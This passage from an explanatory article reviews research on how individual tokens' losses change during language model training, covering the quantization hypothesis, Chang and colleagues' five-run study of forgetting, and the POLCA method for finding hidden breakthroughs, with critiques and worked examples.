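The single-token curves all plot loss against model size, and each point comes from a separate model. Michaud and colleagues also evaluated the four smallest models at 143 checkpoints each during training, but they report only the mean loss and the distribution of losses. The share of tokens with near-zero loss grows during training, much as it does with model size. They do not plot any single token's loss against training step, so their only evidence for sudden drops during training comes from the parity task.

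In the theory, a large enough model learns the *k*-th quantum at a particular training step, and a model trained for long enough learns it only if the model is above a particular size. The loss on a monogenic token should therefore drop sharply with both training steps and model size. In real models, either drop could occur without the other.

A token's loss can drop sharply with model size without dropping sharply during training, and vice versa. For example, the loss might fall slowly throughout training in every model, but end at 6 nats in models below a billion parameters and at 1 nat in those above. Alternatively, every model might learn the token abruptly at step 20,000, but the loss might settle at 4 nats in the smallest model, 3.5 in the next, and so on, improving gradually with size. Accuracy on the BIG-Bench breakthrough tasks behaved like the first example.

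The theory also relates the exponents for model size and training steps, so an exponent of 0.083 for size implies 0.077 for steps. The measured values for steps in Pythia were between 0.037 and 0.06. This mismatch is not decisive evidence against the theory, because a model of fixed size also runs out of capacity, which the formula for steps does not include. Michaud and colleagues also compared the exponents for size and data in many earlier studies and found them too inconsistent to support or contradict the theory.

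### Why gradual curves don't refute the hypothesis

Suppose the loss on a token falls from 6 nats to 1 over the seven Pythia sizes, by about 0.8 nats with each increase in size. Fifty quanta that each lower the loss by 0.1 nats could produce that curve, if models acquire about eight of them at each increase. A smooth process with no discrete units could produce the same curve. The hypothesis is therefore consistent with both a sharp drop, explained by one quantum, and a gradual decline, explained by many.

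Finer measurements would help only up to a point. If the loss on a token varies by 0.1 nats from one run to the next, steps of that size can't be distinguished from noise, however many model sizes or checkpoints are measured. Some researchers have since tried other ways to split a gradual curve into separate steps.

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They accept that a smooth process might explain gradual curves more simply than many hidden quanta would.

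Tokens whose loss rises with model size are harder for the theory to explain. A larger model should have every quantum that a smaller one has, plus others, and each quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that use it. Yet Xia and colleagues generated texts that larger OPT models predicted worse than smaller ones did. The theory could explain this if a quantum could also raise the loss on some tokens, as induction heads did for "Mrs Potter", but it would then rule out even fewer curves.

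### Looking for the quanta themselves

If the curves aren't enough to answer the question, another approach is to identify the quanta and check how often a model uses each one. Michaud and colleagues tried this with gradients. The gradient for a token shows how the loss on that token would change if each of the network's weights changed slightly. If two tokens have similar gradients, the model probably uses some of the same mechanisms to predict them.

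"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" took 10,000 tokens on which the smallest Pythia model had a loss below 0.1 nats and sorted them into 400 clusters by the similarity of their gradients. It left out tokens that the model could predict by copying a repeated sequence, because these were common and clustered badly. Many of the clusters made sense. One contained numbers that continued a numerical sequence. In most clusters, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognizable reason.

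Given a model-size exponent α of 0.083, the theory predicts that cluster size falls with rank as a power law with exponent −(1 + α), or −1.083. Michaud and colleagues repeated the clustering with different numbers of clusters and measured about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more. They consider this compatible with the theory, but the test is weak. An uncertainty of 0.2 allows α to be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44, so doubling model size could remove between 3% and 26% of the excess loss. The same method was off by about 0.3 on the parity task, where it gave about −1.1 and the true exponent was −1.4.

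The clusters also come from a single trained model, so tokens that rely on the same mechanism would cluster together whether that mechanism formed suddenly or slowly. The method also treats each token as monogenic, or dependent on a single learned skill, which Michaud and colleagues consider unrealistic.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) argues that researchers can find quanta only by searching for them after training, and that the quanta they find often do not correspond to skills a person would recognize. It also criticizes the theory for usually treating skills as independent, when some plainly build on others. Michaud and colleagues had already suggested in 2023 that quanta might depend on one another in a hierarchy.

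### Quanta that depend on other quanta

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) developed that suggestion in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They propose that the time a network takes to learn a quantum is proportional to the quantum's difficulty divided by the share of examples that require it. The difficulty depends on what the network has already learned. For instance, a network that can already square numbers learns to compute eighth powers more easily.

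They checked the basic mechanism on 64 separate parity tasks. The transition in the mean loss took 22.6 times as long as the transition for the median task, which quantifies the contrast that Michaud and colleagues had described. More frequent tasks again tended to be learned earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time.

When tasks built on one another, the order in which networks learned them did not depend on frequency alone. Networks learned the simpler task first when the composite task containing it came up only 1.1 times as often. When composite tasks came up five times as often, networks learned most of them first, apparently without building on the simpler tasks. Networks can thus learn the same tasks in different orders depending on the data, so there may be no single sequence of quanta that every model learns.

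In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined two parities, one private to the task and one that all the tasks shared. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. On one task highlighted in the paper, the loss dropped to about half a bit when the network learned the private parity, stayed there, and dropped again when it learned the shared one. A polygenic token with only two quanta should show the same two-step drop.

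That curve averages over all the inputs of one task, however, and the losses on single inputs behave differently. They can be worked out from the definition of the task. Before a network learns either parity, the best it can do is predict 1 with a probability of three-quarters. Once it has learned the private parity, it can predict the answer with certainty if that parity is 0, but the answer remains uncertain if it is 1.

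| Private parity | Shared parity | Share of inputs | Loss with neither parity | With the private one | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 50% | 0.42 bits | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0.42 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Mean | | | 0.81 bits | 0.5 bits | 0 |

The loss drops once on half the inputs, drops twice on a quarter, and rises before it falls on the remaining quarter. All of them require the same two parities in general. So even in a network where learning is discrete, the number of drops in a single curve doesn't reveal how many quanta are involved, and a token with one sharp drop isn't necessarily monogenic.

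Minniti and colleagues also trained a transformer to turn numerals into English number names and recovered candidate quanta from its checkpoints. This task is closer to language than parity is, but it is still narrow and has explicit rules, so the result doesn't show whether ordinary text has the same structure.

### Power-law frequencies without sudden learning

The assumption about frequencies can hold even if learning is not sudden. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) supports that part of the hypothesis by deriving subtasks with power-law frequencies from a model of how data points form clusters. But it suggests that networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel instead of completing them one by one. The original formula for training steps is compatible with parallel learning, since it counts each quantum's learning time from the start of training, but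 it leaves out any partial benefit before that time is up.

Recent studies report different typical shapes for a single token's loss curve during training. Wang and colleagues describe plateaus separated by a localized drop, and in their plotted examples, the same token's loss drops at similar times in three runs. *Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* follows tokens through the pretraining of OLMo-2, an open language model, and finds noisy curves with no obvious common form, though a power law fits a substantial fraction of them well.

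A good fit of a power law or a single step to one noisy curve does not establish whether the loss fell smoothly, in one step, or in a series of small steps. Comparing several runs of the same model is more informative, because a drop caused by noise should not recur at the same point in every run.

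## One million tokens followed through five runs of the same small model

Chang and colleagues compared five runs of one small model in a study released in 2023 and published after peer review in 2024. The loss on a given token followed much the same path in every run, often including its sudden rises and falls, so chance probably doesn't explain most of these changes. It is unclear how common the changes are, because the researchers counted them only in small and extreme groups of tokens.

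### Five runs with the same settings

The model has 124 million parameters and the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It reads at most 128 tokens at a time. Chang and colleagues trained it five times on English web text, each time with different random starting weights and a different shuffle of the text. All five runs used the same learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. The learning rate rose for the first 10,000 steps (the warm-up) and then declined linearly.

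Each run lasted 1 million steps of 32,768 tokens, or about 33 billion tokens. The training set contained 5.1 billion, so each model went through it more than six times. The 222 checkpoints are 100 steps apart at the start and 25,000 apart at the end. About 50 fall in the first 10,000 steps, and 11 in the last quarter of training.

The researchers had the models continue 100 passages at each stage. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a period. After 1,000 steps, 86.5% of the continuations contained the phrase "of the first". By 10,000 steps, the models generally wrote coherent sentences.

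The losses changed in a similar order. Around step 1,000 they were most like those of a unigram model, which predicts tokens only from how common each one is. They then came closest to those of 2-gram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models, in that order. An n-gram model predicts the next token from the n − 1 tokens before it.

### From a noisy curve to five numbers

Chang and colleagues smoothed out the noise in each token's surprisal by fitting a curve with 25 segments along the logarithm of the training step. They describe the segments as linear, but pyGAM, the software library they cite, builds curves from smooth splines with a penalty on bending, so the segments may be slightly curved.

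If the segments are equally long on the logarithmic axis, the step number grows by about 44% over each one. A segment near step 1,000 covers about 440 steps, but the last covers about 300,000, nearly a third of the run. A late change can therefore look sudden on the fitted curve even if it took a large part of training. The smoothing also flattens brief spikes and may overshoot a sharp drop, adding a small false rise.

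The researchers reduced each token's curves to five measures:

- Final surprisal is the mean surprisal over the last quarter of training.
- Late variability is the standard deviation of surprisal over the same quarter.
- Age of acquisition is the logarithm of the step at which the fitted curve first passes the halfway point between random guessing and its own minimum.
- Forgettability is the sum of all the rises along the fitted curve, each measured from a low point to the next high point.
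- Variability between runs is the mean squared distance between the token's fitted curves, taken over every pair of runs.

Age of acquisition comes from *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (Chang and Bergen, 2022), which measured it for over 600 words. Chang and Bergen averaged each word's surprisal over all its occurrences and fitted an S-shaped curve to the average. The surprisal of a single token in context often has peaks and dips that an S-shaped curve cannot follow, so the later study used a more flexible curve.

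An invented example shows how two of the measures work. Suppose a token's fitted curve starts at 15.6 bits, the surprisal of a random guess, and has these turning points:

| Step | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| Start | 15.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 6 bits |
| 5,000 | 9 bits |
| 50,000 | 3 bits |
| 200,000 | 4 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 2 bits |

Forgettability measures how much a curve rises in total. This curve rises twice, by 3 bits and by 1 bit, so its forgettability is 4 bits. A single rise of 4 bits would give the same score whether it took a hundred steps or half the run, and whether or not the loss later fell.

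The curve's minimum is 2 bits, and halfway between 15.6 and 2 is 8.8 bits, where the model gives the token a probability of about 1 in 450. The curve first drops below that level before step 1,000. This first crossing sets the token's age of acquisition, even though the curve climbs back above the level around step 5,000.

This is a low threshold for calling a token acquired. Even if the model ends up predicting a token with certainty, the halfway point is 7.8 bits, a probability of 0.45%. For a very common token such as "the", a model can reach that probability just by learning overall frequencies, before it uses any context.

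### How closely the runs agree

Chang and colleagues compared runs by measuring the distance from a token's fitted curve in one run to the curves of all the tokens in another. At the median, the same token's curve in the other run was closer than those of 99.93% of other tokens. With a million tokens, about 700 other curves were still closer, and half of all tokens matched less well than that. The unsmoothed curves gave similar results, so the fitting did not create the agreement.

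Chance could not produce a match this close for a typical token. But the distance between two curves depends on their heights as well as on when they change. A token whose loss falls smoothly to an unusual level would also match itself well across runs, so the 99.93% is only indirect evidence about sudden changes.

The forgettability scores are more direct evidence. Their correlation between runs is 0.79, so a token whose loss rises a lot in one run tends to do so in the others. The researchers also plot loss curves for two highly forgettable tokens, and the peaks and dips line up in all five runs. One of these tokens is "lane", the second half of "fastlane", in a passage about a tool of that name. But they do not report how often a sudden rise in one run recurs at the same point in the others.

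Other measures vary in how well they repeat across runs. Final surprisal correlates at 0.98 between runs, age of acquisition at 0.84 and late variability at 0.65. Some changes are also specific to one run. Around step 500,000, a small, brief rise in one model's mean loss temporarily made its losses less like those of the other four.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, argue that correlations between surprisals can be misleading. Two untrained models both give every token almost the same probability, yet their surprisals are nearly uncorrelated because the small remaining differences are random. Fehlauer and colleagues instead compared the models' probabilities for every possible next token, using 4,662 tokens of text and five runs each of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

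The runs became more alike while they learned token frequencies, then less alike until about step 2,000 as they began to use context. After that, runs of the larger models slowly grew more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The mean loss fell throughout. On rare tokens, the runs ended further apart than they were at initialization.

This limits what the agreement between loss curves can show, because two runs can have the same loss curve for a token and still assign different probabilities to the alternatives. It does not undermine the 99.93% figure, which is based on distances between curves rather than correlations.

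### Counts from two extreme groups

Chang and colleagues give two counts of curve shapes that bear on forgetting.

There were 269 tokens in both the top 5% for forgettability and the bottom 5% for final surprisal. The loss on these tokens rose a lot at some point, but the model predicted them very well at the end. For 92% of them, the loss rose by more than 2.5 bits and the model later recovered. A rise of 2.5 bits divides the token's probability by about 5.7.

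They also found 32 tokens in both the bottom 5% for forgettability and the top 5% for final surprisal. For 25 of these (78%), surprisal never moved more than 20% from its starting value. A 20% fall from 15.6 bits would multiply a token's probability by almost nine, but only from about 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,700, so the model never came close to predicting these tokens.

Neither percentage is a share of all tokens. The 269 tokens are 0.027% of the million, and the 32 tokens are 0.0032%. If forgettability and final surprisal were unrelated, each group would contain about 2,500 tokens. The groups are much smaller because the two measures are correlated at 0.62, which makes these combinations unusual.

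The way the researchers chose the 269 tokens also explains much of the 92%. A token needs a large total rise in loss to be in the top 5% for forgettability, and its final surprisal can be very low only if the loss came down again. The count also shows that the total usually includes at least one big rise, not just small ones. The researchers call these rises sudden, but their stated threshold is based only on size. They say individual tokens "often" show sudden changes but give no figure for the whole million.

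### What predicts a token's curve

Chang and colleagues then asked which features of a text predict the five measures. They averaged each measure over the runs and fitted a linear regression, which predicts that average from a weighted sum of features. The first feature was the target token's frequency in the training data. The second was its 5-gram probability, meaning how often it follows the previous four tokens. They adjusted the 5-gram probability for frequency, so the table shows only what it adds beyond frequency.

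| Measure | Variance explained by token frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | Explained by all six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5 points | 61.2% |
| Late variability | 24.8% | 5.0 points | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | 76.3% | 0.1 points | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | 8.3% | 14.9 points | 27.2% |
| Variability between runs | 19.5% | 4.2 points | 28.1% |

Models acquire frequent tokens earlier, predict them better in the end and forget them less. The effect on age of acquisition is very strong, probably partly because the definition sets a low bar. A model can pass the halfway point for many common tokens by learning frequencies alone. But Wang and colleagues have since found an effect of frequency under a different definition. The average learning time from their own curve fit is later for rarer tokens, and later again for tokens that need more of the preceding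 text to predict.

Forgettability depends more on the local context. A common word can be very unlikely after a particular four-word phrase, and the loss is more likely to rise on such a token than on one that fits the phrase.

The other four features add little: the length of the context, how common its words are, the variety of contexts in which the target token appears, and the target's part of speech. Tokens with longer contexts tend to reach lower final surprisal, but they also tend to be acquired later and forgotten more. The later pieces of split words usually end with low surprisal, but their losses are more likely than those of whole words to rise during training.

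The six features explain only 27% of the variance in forgettability. Most of the rest is not noise, because the correlation of 0.79 between single runs implies that about 95% of the variance in a five-run average should be repeatable. Other properties of the tokens also make their losses rise consistently across runs.

### An early minimum without learning

In the regression, tokens with a higher 5-gram probability have slightly later ages of acquisition, although one would expect a model to learn predictable tokens sooner.

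The researchers suggest that the model never learns many of the tokens it appears to acquire early. They looked at 122 tokens that were in both the lowest 1% for 5-gram probability and the earliest 1% for age of acquisition. On 89% of them, surprisal reached its minimum in the first 1,000 steps, then rose by more than 2.5 bits and fluctuated for the rest of training. On 96%, surprisal never improved on random guessing by more than 5%.

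A 5% improvement lowers surprisal from 15.6 bits to 14.8, which is a probability of about 1 in 29,000. The halfway point is 15.2 bits, or about 1 in 38,000. The model counts as having "acquired" the token when it reaches the halfway point, even though its prediction is hardly better than a random guess.

This happens because age of acquisition is relative to the curve's own minimum. A token whose minimum loss is high has a halfway point that is easy to reach, so its age of acquisition reveals little about learning unless one also knows how low the loss went.

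A low minimum loss would not be conclusive either. Some next tokens cannot be predicted with certainty, so the best possible loss can be well above zero. A model can also have the same loss at two points in training for different reasons, such as relying first on token frequency and later on the meaning of the passage.

### When a rising loss accompanies a better model

Chang and colleagues note that what they call forgetting does not always make a model worse. Suppose "coffee" follows a certain phrase in 90% of texts and "tea" in 10%. Early in training, a model gives "coffee" a probability of 50% and "tea" 30%. Later it gives them 88% and 10%. The probability of "tea" has fallen, but both probabilities are now closer to the real frequencies.

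| Next word | Share of texts | Early loss | Later loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 90% | 1.00 bits | 0.18 bits |
| tea | 10% | 1.74 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Mean | | 1.07 bits | 0.50 bits |

The mean loss falls by more than half, but the loss on "tea" rises by 1.6 bits. If the held-out text contains "tea", that token's loss curve looks like forgetting, although the model has only corrected an overestimate. The loss will not fall again unless the preceding text contains some clue that favors "tea".

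Other rises are temporary and may reflect a change in the kind of pattern the model uses. For example, a token might make up 2% of all text, follow the word just before it only 0.01% of the time, and have a probability of 90% given the whole passage. Its surprisal would be 5.6 bits under a unigram model and 13.3 bits under a 2-gram model, but only 0.15 bits under a model that used the whole passage well. As a language model moved through these stages, its loss on the token would fall, rise by almost 8 bits and then fall again.

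At the peak, this model predicts the token worse than it did before, and far worse than it could using the rest of the passage. The model may still have improved overall, because the 2-gram pattern helps on most other tokens. The 269 tokens with high forgettability and low final surprisal could include many cases of this kind, but the researchers did not check how many.

A single token's loss curve cannot show whether the model has corrected an overestimated probability or lost some ability. Averaging over many texts with similar contexts would help. If the model has only corrected its probabilities, the mean loss over all the continuations should fall, as it does for "coffee" and "tea" together, but if the model has lost something useful, the mean should rise.

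### Do some abilities have to come first?

Chang and colleagues argue from the agreement between runs that certain abilities can develop only after others, or at least only once the model has reached a particular state. If a token's loss drops suddenly at about the same step in every run, the particular examples in that step are unlikely to be the cause, since each run shuffles the data differently. The kind of training data didn't change at that point either. The models or their optimizers must therefore differ in some systematic way from their state at the start.

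The second, weaker version follows fairly directly from the evidence. The stronger version, in which one ability requires another, has several competing explanations.

All five runs followed the same learning-rate schedule, which could help to align the times at which a given token changes across runs. The schedule cannot easily explain why different tokens change at different times within a run. The models resembled a unigram model around step 1,000, when the learning rate was still a tenth of its peak. Fehlauer and colleagues warn that the learning-rate warm-up in Pythia may distort the rapid early changes they observed, and the same could be true here.

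Later evidence makes the declining learning rate a less likely cause. Wang and colleagues kept the rate constant after warm-up in the three runs whose token losses dropped at similar times. But they plot only selected tokens, and all three runs shared the same warm-up, so testing the whole explanation would require runs with different schedules.

The amount of exposure is another possible cause. If a pattern occurs once in every 10 million tokens, a model will have trained on about 330 examples of it by step 100,000, whatever the order of the data. If learning the pattern takes roughly that many examples, the loss will drop at a similar step in every run, even if the pattern depends on no other ability. Michaud and colleagues' parity networks learned separate subtasks suddenly and at different times, usually the common ones first, although no subtask required another.

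Exposure probably isn't the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues trained a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, all equally common, and it still learned the short ones first. A second model, trained mostly on short expressions, learned the examples in a similar order (correlation 0.87). Longer expressions might come later because they build on shorter ones, or because they are harder. Results from the second model don't help distinguish these explanations, since making short expressions more common also favors learning them first.

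A consistent order does not show that learning the earlier tasks is strictly necessary for learning the later ones either, since Minniti and colleagues trained networks that could learn composite tasks before the simpler tasks within them.

The shared progression from unigram to 5-gram predictions could also produce sudden changes at the same time in every run. These statistics are properties of the text, so the predicted probability of a token that is common overall but rare after the preceding word should rise and fall at similar points each time. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports similar phases in other kinds of models and suggests that next-token prediction itself may be their main cause. The phases could occur in this order because a model needs the simpler statistics to learn the more complex ones, or because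 simpler statistics are quicker to learn.

The regression does not test this explanation well. It includes a token's overall frequency and its 5-gram probability, but not its 2-gram, 3-gram or 4-gram probabilities. If a token is likely under one n-gram model and unlikely under the next longer one, its curve should rise at some point. The researchers could check whether such tokens account for some of the unexplained forgetting.

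To show that one ability depends on another, researchers would have to delay the suspected earlier ability by removing the text that teaches it, then check whether the later drop in loss also comes later. Chang and colleagues leave the search for specific dependencies to future work.

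## Splitting each example's loss into directions to find hidden drops

Repeated runs can show that a sudden change in a token's loss is real, but not whether a gradual curve is the sum of several sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, first released in June 2025, Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra argue that it often is. One token can depend on several skills, as Michaud and colleagues' polygenic tokens do. If a model acquires each skill suddenly but at different times, the separate drops in loss can add up to a gradual decline. If one change lowers the token's loss while another raises it, the total may hardly move.

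Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which divides each token's change in loss among directions of movement in the model's weights. An earlier workshop paper, *Loss in the Crowd*, introduced the method. POLCA finds changes that the ordinary loss curve doesn't show, but these changes depend so heavily on the choice of directions that they are weak evidence about how models learn most tokens.

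### Two transitions inside one drop

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) had already suggested that a smooth loss curve may hide many sudden changes. They trained BERT, a model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, three times. In every run, the loss fell steeply over 20,000 to 30,000 steps.

First, some attention heads began to focus on words with a direct grammatical link to the current word, such as the object of a verb. This pattern appeared abruptly and then leveled off, while the loss kept falling. Next, accuracy rose on BLiMP, which tests whether a model scores a grammatical sentence above an ungrammatical near-copy. When Chen and colleagues penalized this kind of attention during training, neither transition clearly appeared. After 100,000 steps, the penalized model's BLiMP accuracy was 67%, compared with 74% for normal BERT.

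Their remark about smooth curves is based on the penalized models, whose loss declined gradually after an early bend at around 6,000 steps. Meanwhile, these models' ability to predict a hidden word in a short snippet of text jumped at one snippet length after another, starting with the longest. Normal BERT seemed to improve at all lengths at once, but its checkpoints were further apart at that stage and may not have captured a sequence of jumps.

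The smooth curve comes from a model with an altered training objective, the jumps are in averages over many snippets, and neither is a single token's loss.

### How POLCA divides a change in loss

A model with 9 million weights is a point in a space of 9 million dimensions, and training moves the point. A direction in this space is a fixed combination of weight changes.

Kangaslahti and colleagues choose directions using the Hessian of the mean training loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. They compute it at a series of checkpoints, and from each one they take the direction of sharpest curvature that is at right angles to all those already chosen. They expect these directions to separate different kinds of prediction. Sharply curved directions can also reflect weights that only oscillate, so the researchers discard any direction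 along which the mean loss rises over training as a whole.

They then estimate how much of the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints comes from movement along each direction:

POLCA = g × d + ½ × λ × d²

Here *g* is the slope of the token's loss along the direction at the first checkpoint, λ is the curvature of that loss along the same direction, and *d* is how far the model moves in that direction before the next checkpoint. This second-order Taylor approximation builds on Loss Change Allocation, an earlier first-order method that assigns changes in the mean loss to individual weights.

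Calculating λ for every token would take a lot of compute, so the researchers estimate it by multiplying the curvature of the mean loss by the change in the token's slope divided by the change in the mean slope. This relies on a slope changing by roughly curvature times distance. If that relation were exact, the formula would reduce to *d* times the average of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints. The relation holds only if movement in other directions leaves the slope unchanged, and the researchers acknowledge that the underlying assumption is probably false for single tokens.

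They report that the curvature term makes little difference in practice. They give a cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between the first-order and second-order curves, but these figures support the claim only if the similarity and distance labels are swapped.

A token's projected loss along a direction starts at zero and is the running sum of its POLCA values for that direction. The researchers cluster the projected-loss curves separately for each direction, after removing tokens whose projected loss rises overall, about half of them on average. They use HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of similar curves and sets aside outliers. They assume that tokens in a cluster share a skill, because their losses change at similar times along the same direction.

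### A flat loss with two sudden parts

In this invented example, a token's loss stays at 3 nats throughout training. The loss has a slope of 2 along each of two directions and no curvature. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the model moves −0.5 along the first direction and +0.5 along the second. In each of the other two intervals, it moves only −0.01 and +0.01 along them.

| Checkpoint | Projected loss, direction 1 | Projected loss, direction 2 | Token's loss |
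|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 nats |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | 3 nats |
| 3 | −1.02 | +1.02 | 3 nats |
| 4 | −1.04 | +1.04 | 3 nats |

The token's ordinary loss curve is flat, but POLCA finds a sudden fall of 1 nat along one direction and an equal rise along the other. In the experiments, the filter would keep this token for direction 1 and remove it for direction 2. The published clusters therefore show falls but leave out the net rises that may cancel them.

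### Adding three-digit numbers

For the first experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers. They trained it for 10,000 steps, with 64 sums per step, and took one direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. They then followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 held-out sums.

The experiment tested whether the clusters would match the skills of handling each digit position and carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Clustering the digits on their ordinary loss produced two clusters, which partly separated the digit positions but not the carries. POLCA produced three clusters along each of the first two directions. Along the first direction, one cluster consisted mostly of thousands digits. Along the second, 90% of the digits in one cluster involved a carry.

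To identify a breakthrough, the researchers used the same formula as Chen and colleagues, which finds the step *t* where this quantity is largest:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here *f* is the curve and Δ is 100 steps. The quantity measures how much the slope increases at *t*. A cluster counted as having a "hidden breakthrough" if the average *t* of its tokens was after step 1,000, because the mean loss had leveled off by then.

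The table compares POLCA with other curves and with other choices of direction. The carry figures leave out clusters whose carries are mostly into the thousands place, because nearly every method separated those.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries in a cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in ordinary loss | 52.4% | 0% |
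| Loss change along 50 single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along POLCA's directions | 66.4% | 28.4% |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 85.6% | 30.4% |

If all three-digit numbers are equally likely, about 47% of tens and hundreds digits receive a carry, so the 51.4% for the ordinary loss is hardly better than picking those digits at random, while POLCA's 97.3% is far better. POLCA's best cluster contained 74% of the carries, not counting outliers.

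The 35.5% is a share of clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues don't report what share of tokens have hidden breakthroughs, and it can't be calculated from their figures because clusters differ in size, a token can belong to clusters along several directions, and outliers belong to none. They also don't give the total number of clusters.

### English text

The second model had three layers and 40 million parameters. The researchers trained it on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 held-out tokens, with checkpoints every 200 steps. They report using 30 directions taken 750 steps apart, which would require 22,500 steps of training, but they list only 14,000.

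They discarded four directions because the mean loss rose along them. Of the other 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, meaning that one or two parts of speech made up at least 70% of the tokens at some position in or just before the target. The printed examples have two or three clusters per direction. One cluster contains words such as "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and another contains commas after parenthetical phrases. Several contain only repeated line breaks or the filler tokens that pad short texts.

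Clustering on the ordinary loss again gave two clusters, one of filler tokens and one of later pieces of split nouns. Their curves changed suddenly only very early in training. Some POLCA clusters had sudden changes later, while their average ordinary loss remained smooth. For English, the researchers don't count hidden breakthroughs or report a comparison with random directions.

Those smooth curves are averages over all the tokens in a cluster, and the arithmetic plots show medians. Either can be smooth even if individual tokens' losses drop suddenly at different times. The plots therefore don't establish the central claim that sudden changes are hidden within a single token's loss curve.

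### Could the method create the steps?

The rule for finding breakthroughs sets no minimum size for a breakthrough. Every curve has a point where its slope increases most, even if the curve is only noise. For independent noise over 10,000 steps, that point would fall at around step 5,000 on average, so a cluster of such curves would count as having a hidden breakthrough.

As printed, the rule also finds the end of a drop in loss instead of its beginning. For a curve with values of 0, 0, −1 and −1 at intervals of Δ, the quantity is −1 at the second point, where the drop begins, and +1 at the third, where it ends. Chen and colleagues used the rule on accuracy, where it does find the beginning of a jump. On a loss curve, it can count a long, gradual decline that levels off after step 1,000.

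Tokens in a cluster may also change together without sharing a skill. The distance *d* in the formula is the same for every token, so a sudden movement along a direction simultaneously changes the projected loss of all tokens with a slope in that direction. Tokens with slopes of opposite sign would then have mirror-image curves, as two groups of noun phrases did in the English experiment. This pattern could reflect two competing skills, as the researchers suggest, or one sudden movement that affects many unrelated tokens.

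The choice of directions matters even more. In the invented example, replacing the two directions with the two diagonals between them gives the token's loss a slope of 2.83 along one diagonal and zero along the other. The model moves only along the second, so both projected losses stay at zero throughout, and the hidden changes disappear even though the training run is identical. Finding sudden changes in one set of directions therefore can't establish that learning consists of them, unless there is an independent reason to prefer those directions.

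Kangaslahti and colleagues tested their choice of directions with two controls. Random directions gave hidden breakthroughs in only 3.1% of clusters, so the clustering and the breakthrough rule don't produce them regardless of direction. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints gave 30.4%, close to the original 35.5%. But the shuffled version still uses Hessians from the same checkpoints, so it is weak evidence on whether sharply curved directions are the right ones. Bao, Bietti and colleagues, in *Hessian Inertia in Neural Networks*, found that the directions of sharpest curvature tend not to move much during training. If that is true here, changing the order should make little difference.

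The gap between 35.5% and 3.1% may arise because sharply curved directions reveal real learning, or because they oscillate more. Song, Ahn and Yun, in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces*, examined whether networks can train using only the part of each update that lies along these directions, and concluded that the apparent alignment between gradients and the directions is spurious. POLCA filters out directions along which the mean loss rises overall, but a direction that oscillates late in training can still pass. Kangaslahti and colleagues think the high count of hidden breakthroughs comes mostly from how they chose the directions. Even the squared slope, which doesn't measure a change in loss, gave 28.4% along the same directions.

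The carry clusters are better evidence that POLCA finds something meaningful, because the researchers could check them against the actual sums. But random directions also produced a cluster with 90.2% carries and almost no hidden breakthroughs overall. POLCA can evidently separate carries from other digits without any late sudden change, so a cluster made up mostly of carries doesn't show that the model learned to carry suddenly.

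The researchers also don't compare the sum of the projected losses with the actual change in loss, so it is unclear how closely the two match. In the arithmetic experiment, the axis for projected loss along the second direction goes down to −4, but the axis for the ordinary loss is marked only up to 2. A token's loss cannot fall by more than its starting value. If the projected loss falls by nearly 4 nats, either the loss must rise a lot along other directions or the approximation must have a large error.

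The learning-rate schedule is unlikely to have caused the late changes, since the rate was constant after the first 100 steps. But only one run of each model is reported. A stronger test would take the clusters from one run and check whether the same tokens change together in another run, with newly computed directions. This would also show whether the clustering had merely grouped tokens with similar noise.

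Even POLCA could miss some learning, because it tracks only changes in loss. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* that models trained on such tasks learned useful intermediate computations while the loss barely improved, before it dropped abruptly. Removing individual computations damaged performance, even though learning them had not by itself lowered the loss.

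POLCA remains untested on models of ordinary size. The peer-reviewed version, which Kangaslahti and colleagues published in 2026, used the same two small models, and no one appears to have reported results for a larger one since. Calculating the Hessian takes a lot of compute, and the method needs many closely spaced checkpoints. The researchers suggest that directions requiring less compute would work nearly as well, because the alternatives they tried also found fairly pure carry clusters. Such directions may be good enough for finding skills, but the random directions, which required the least compute, missed nearly all the hidden breakthroughs.

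## A step-shaped curve fitted to every token in models of up to 6 billion parameters
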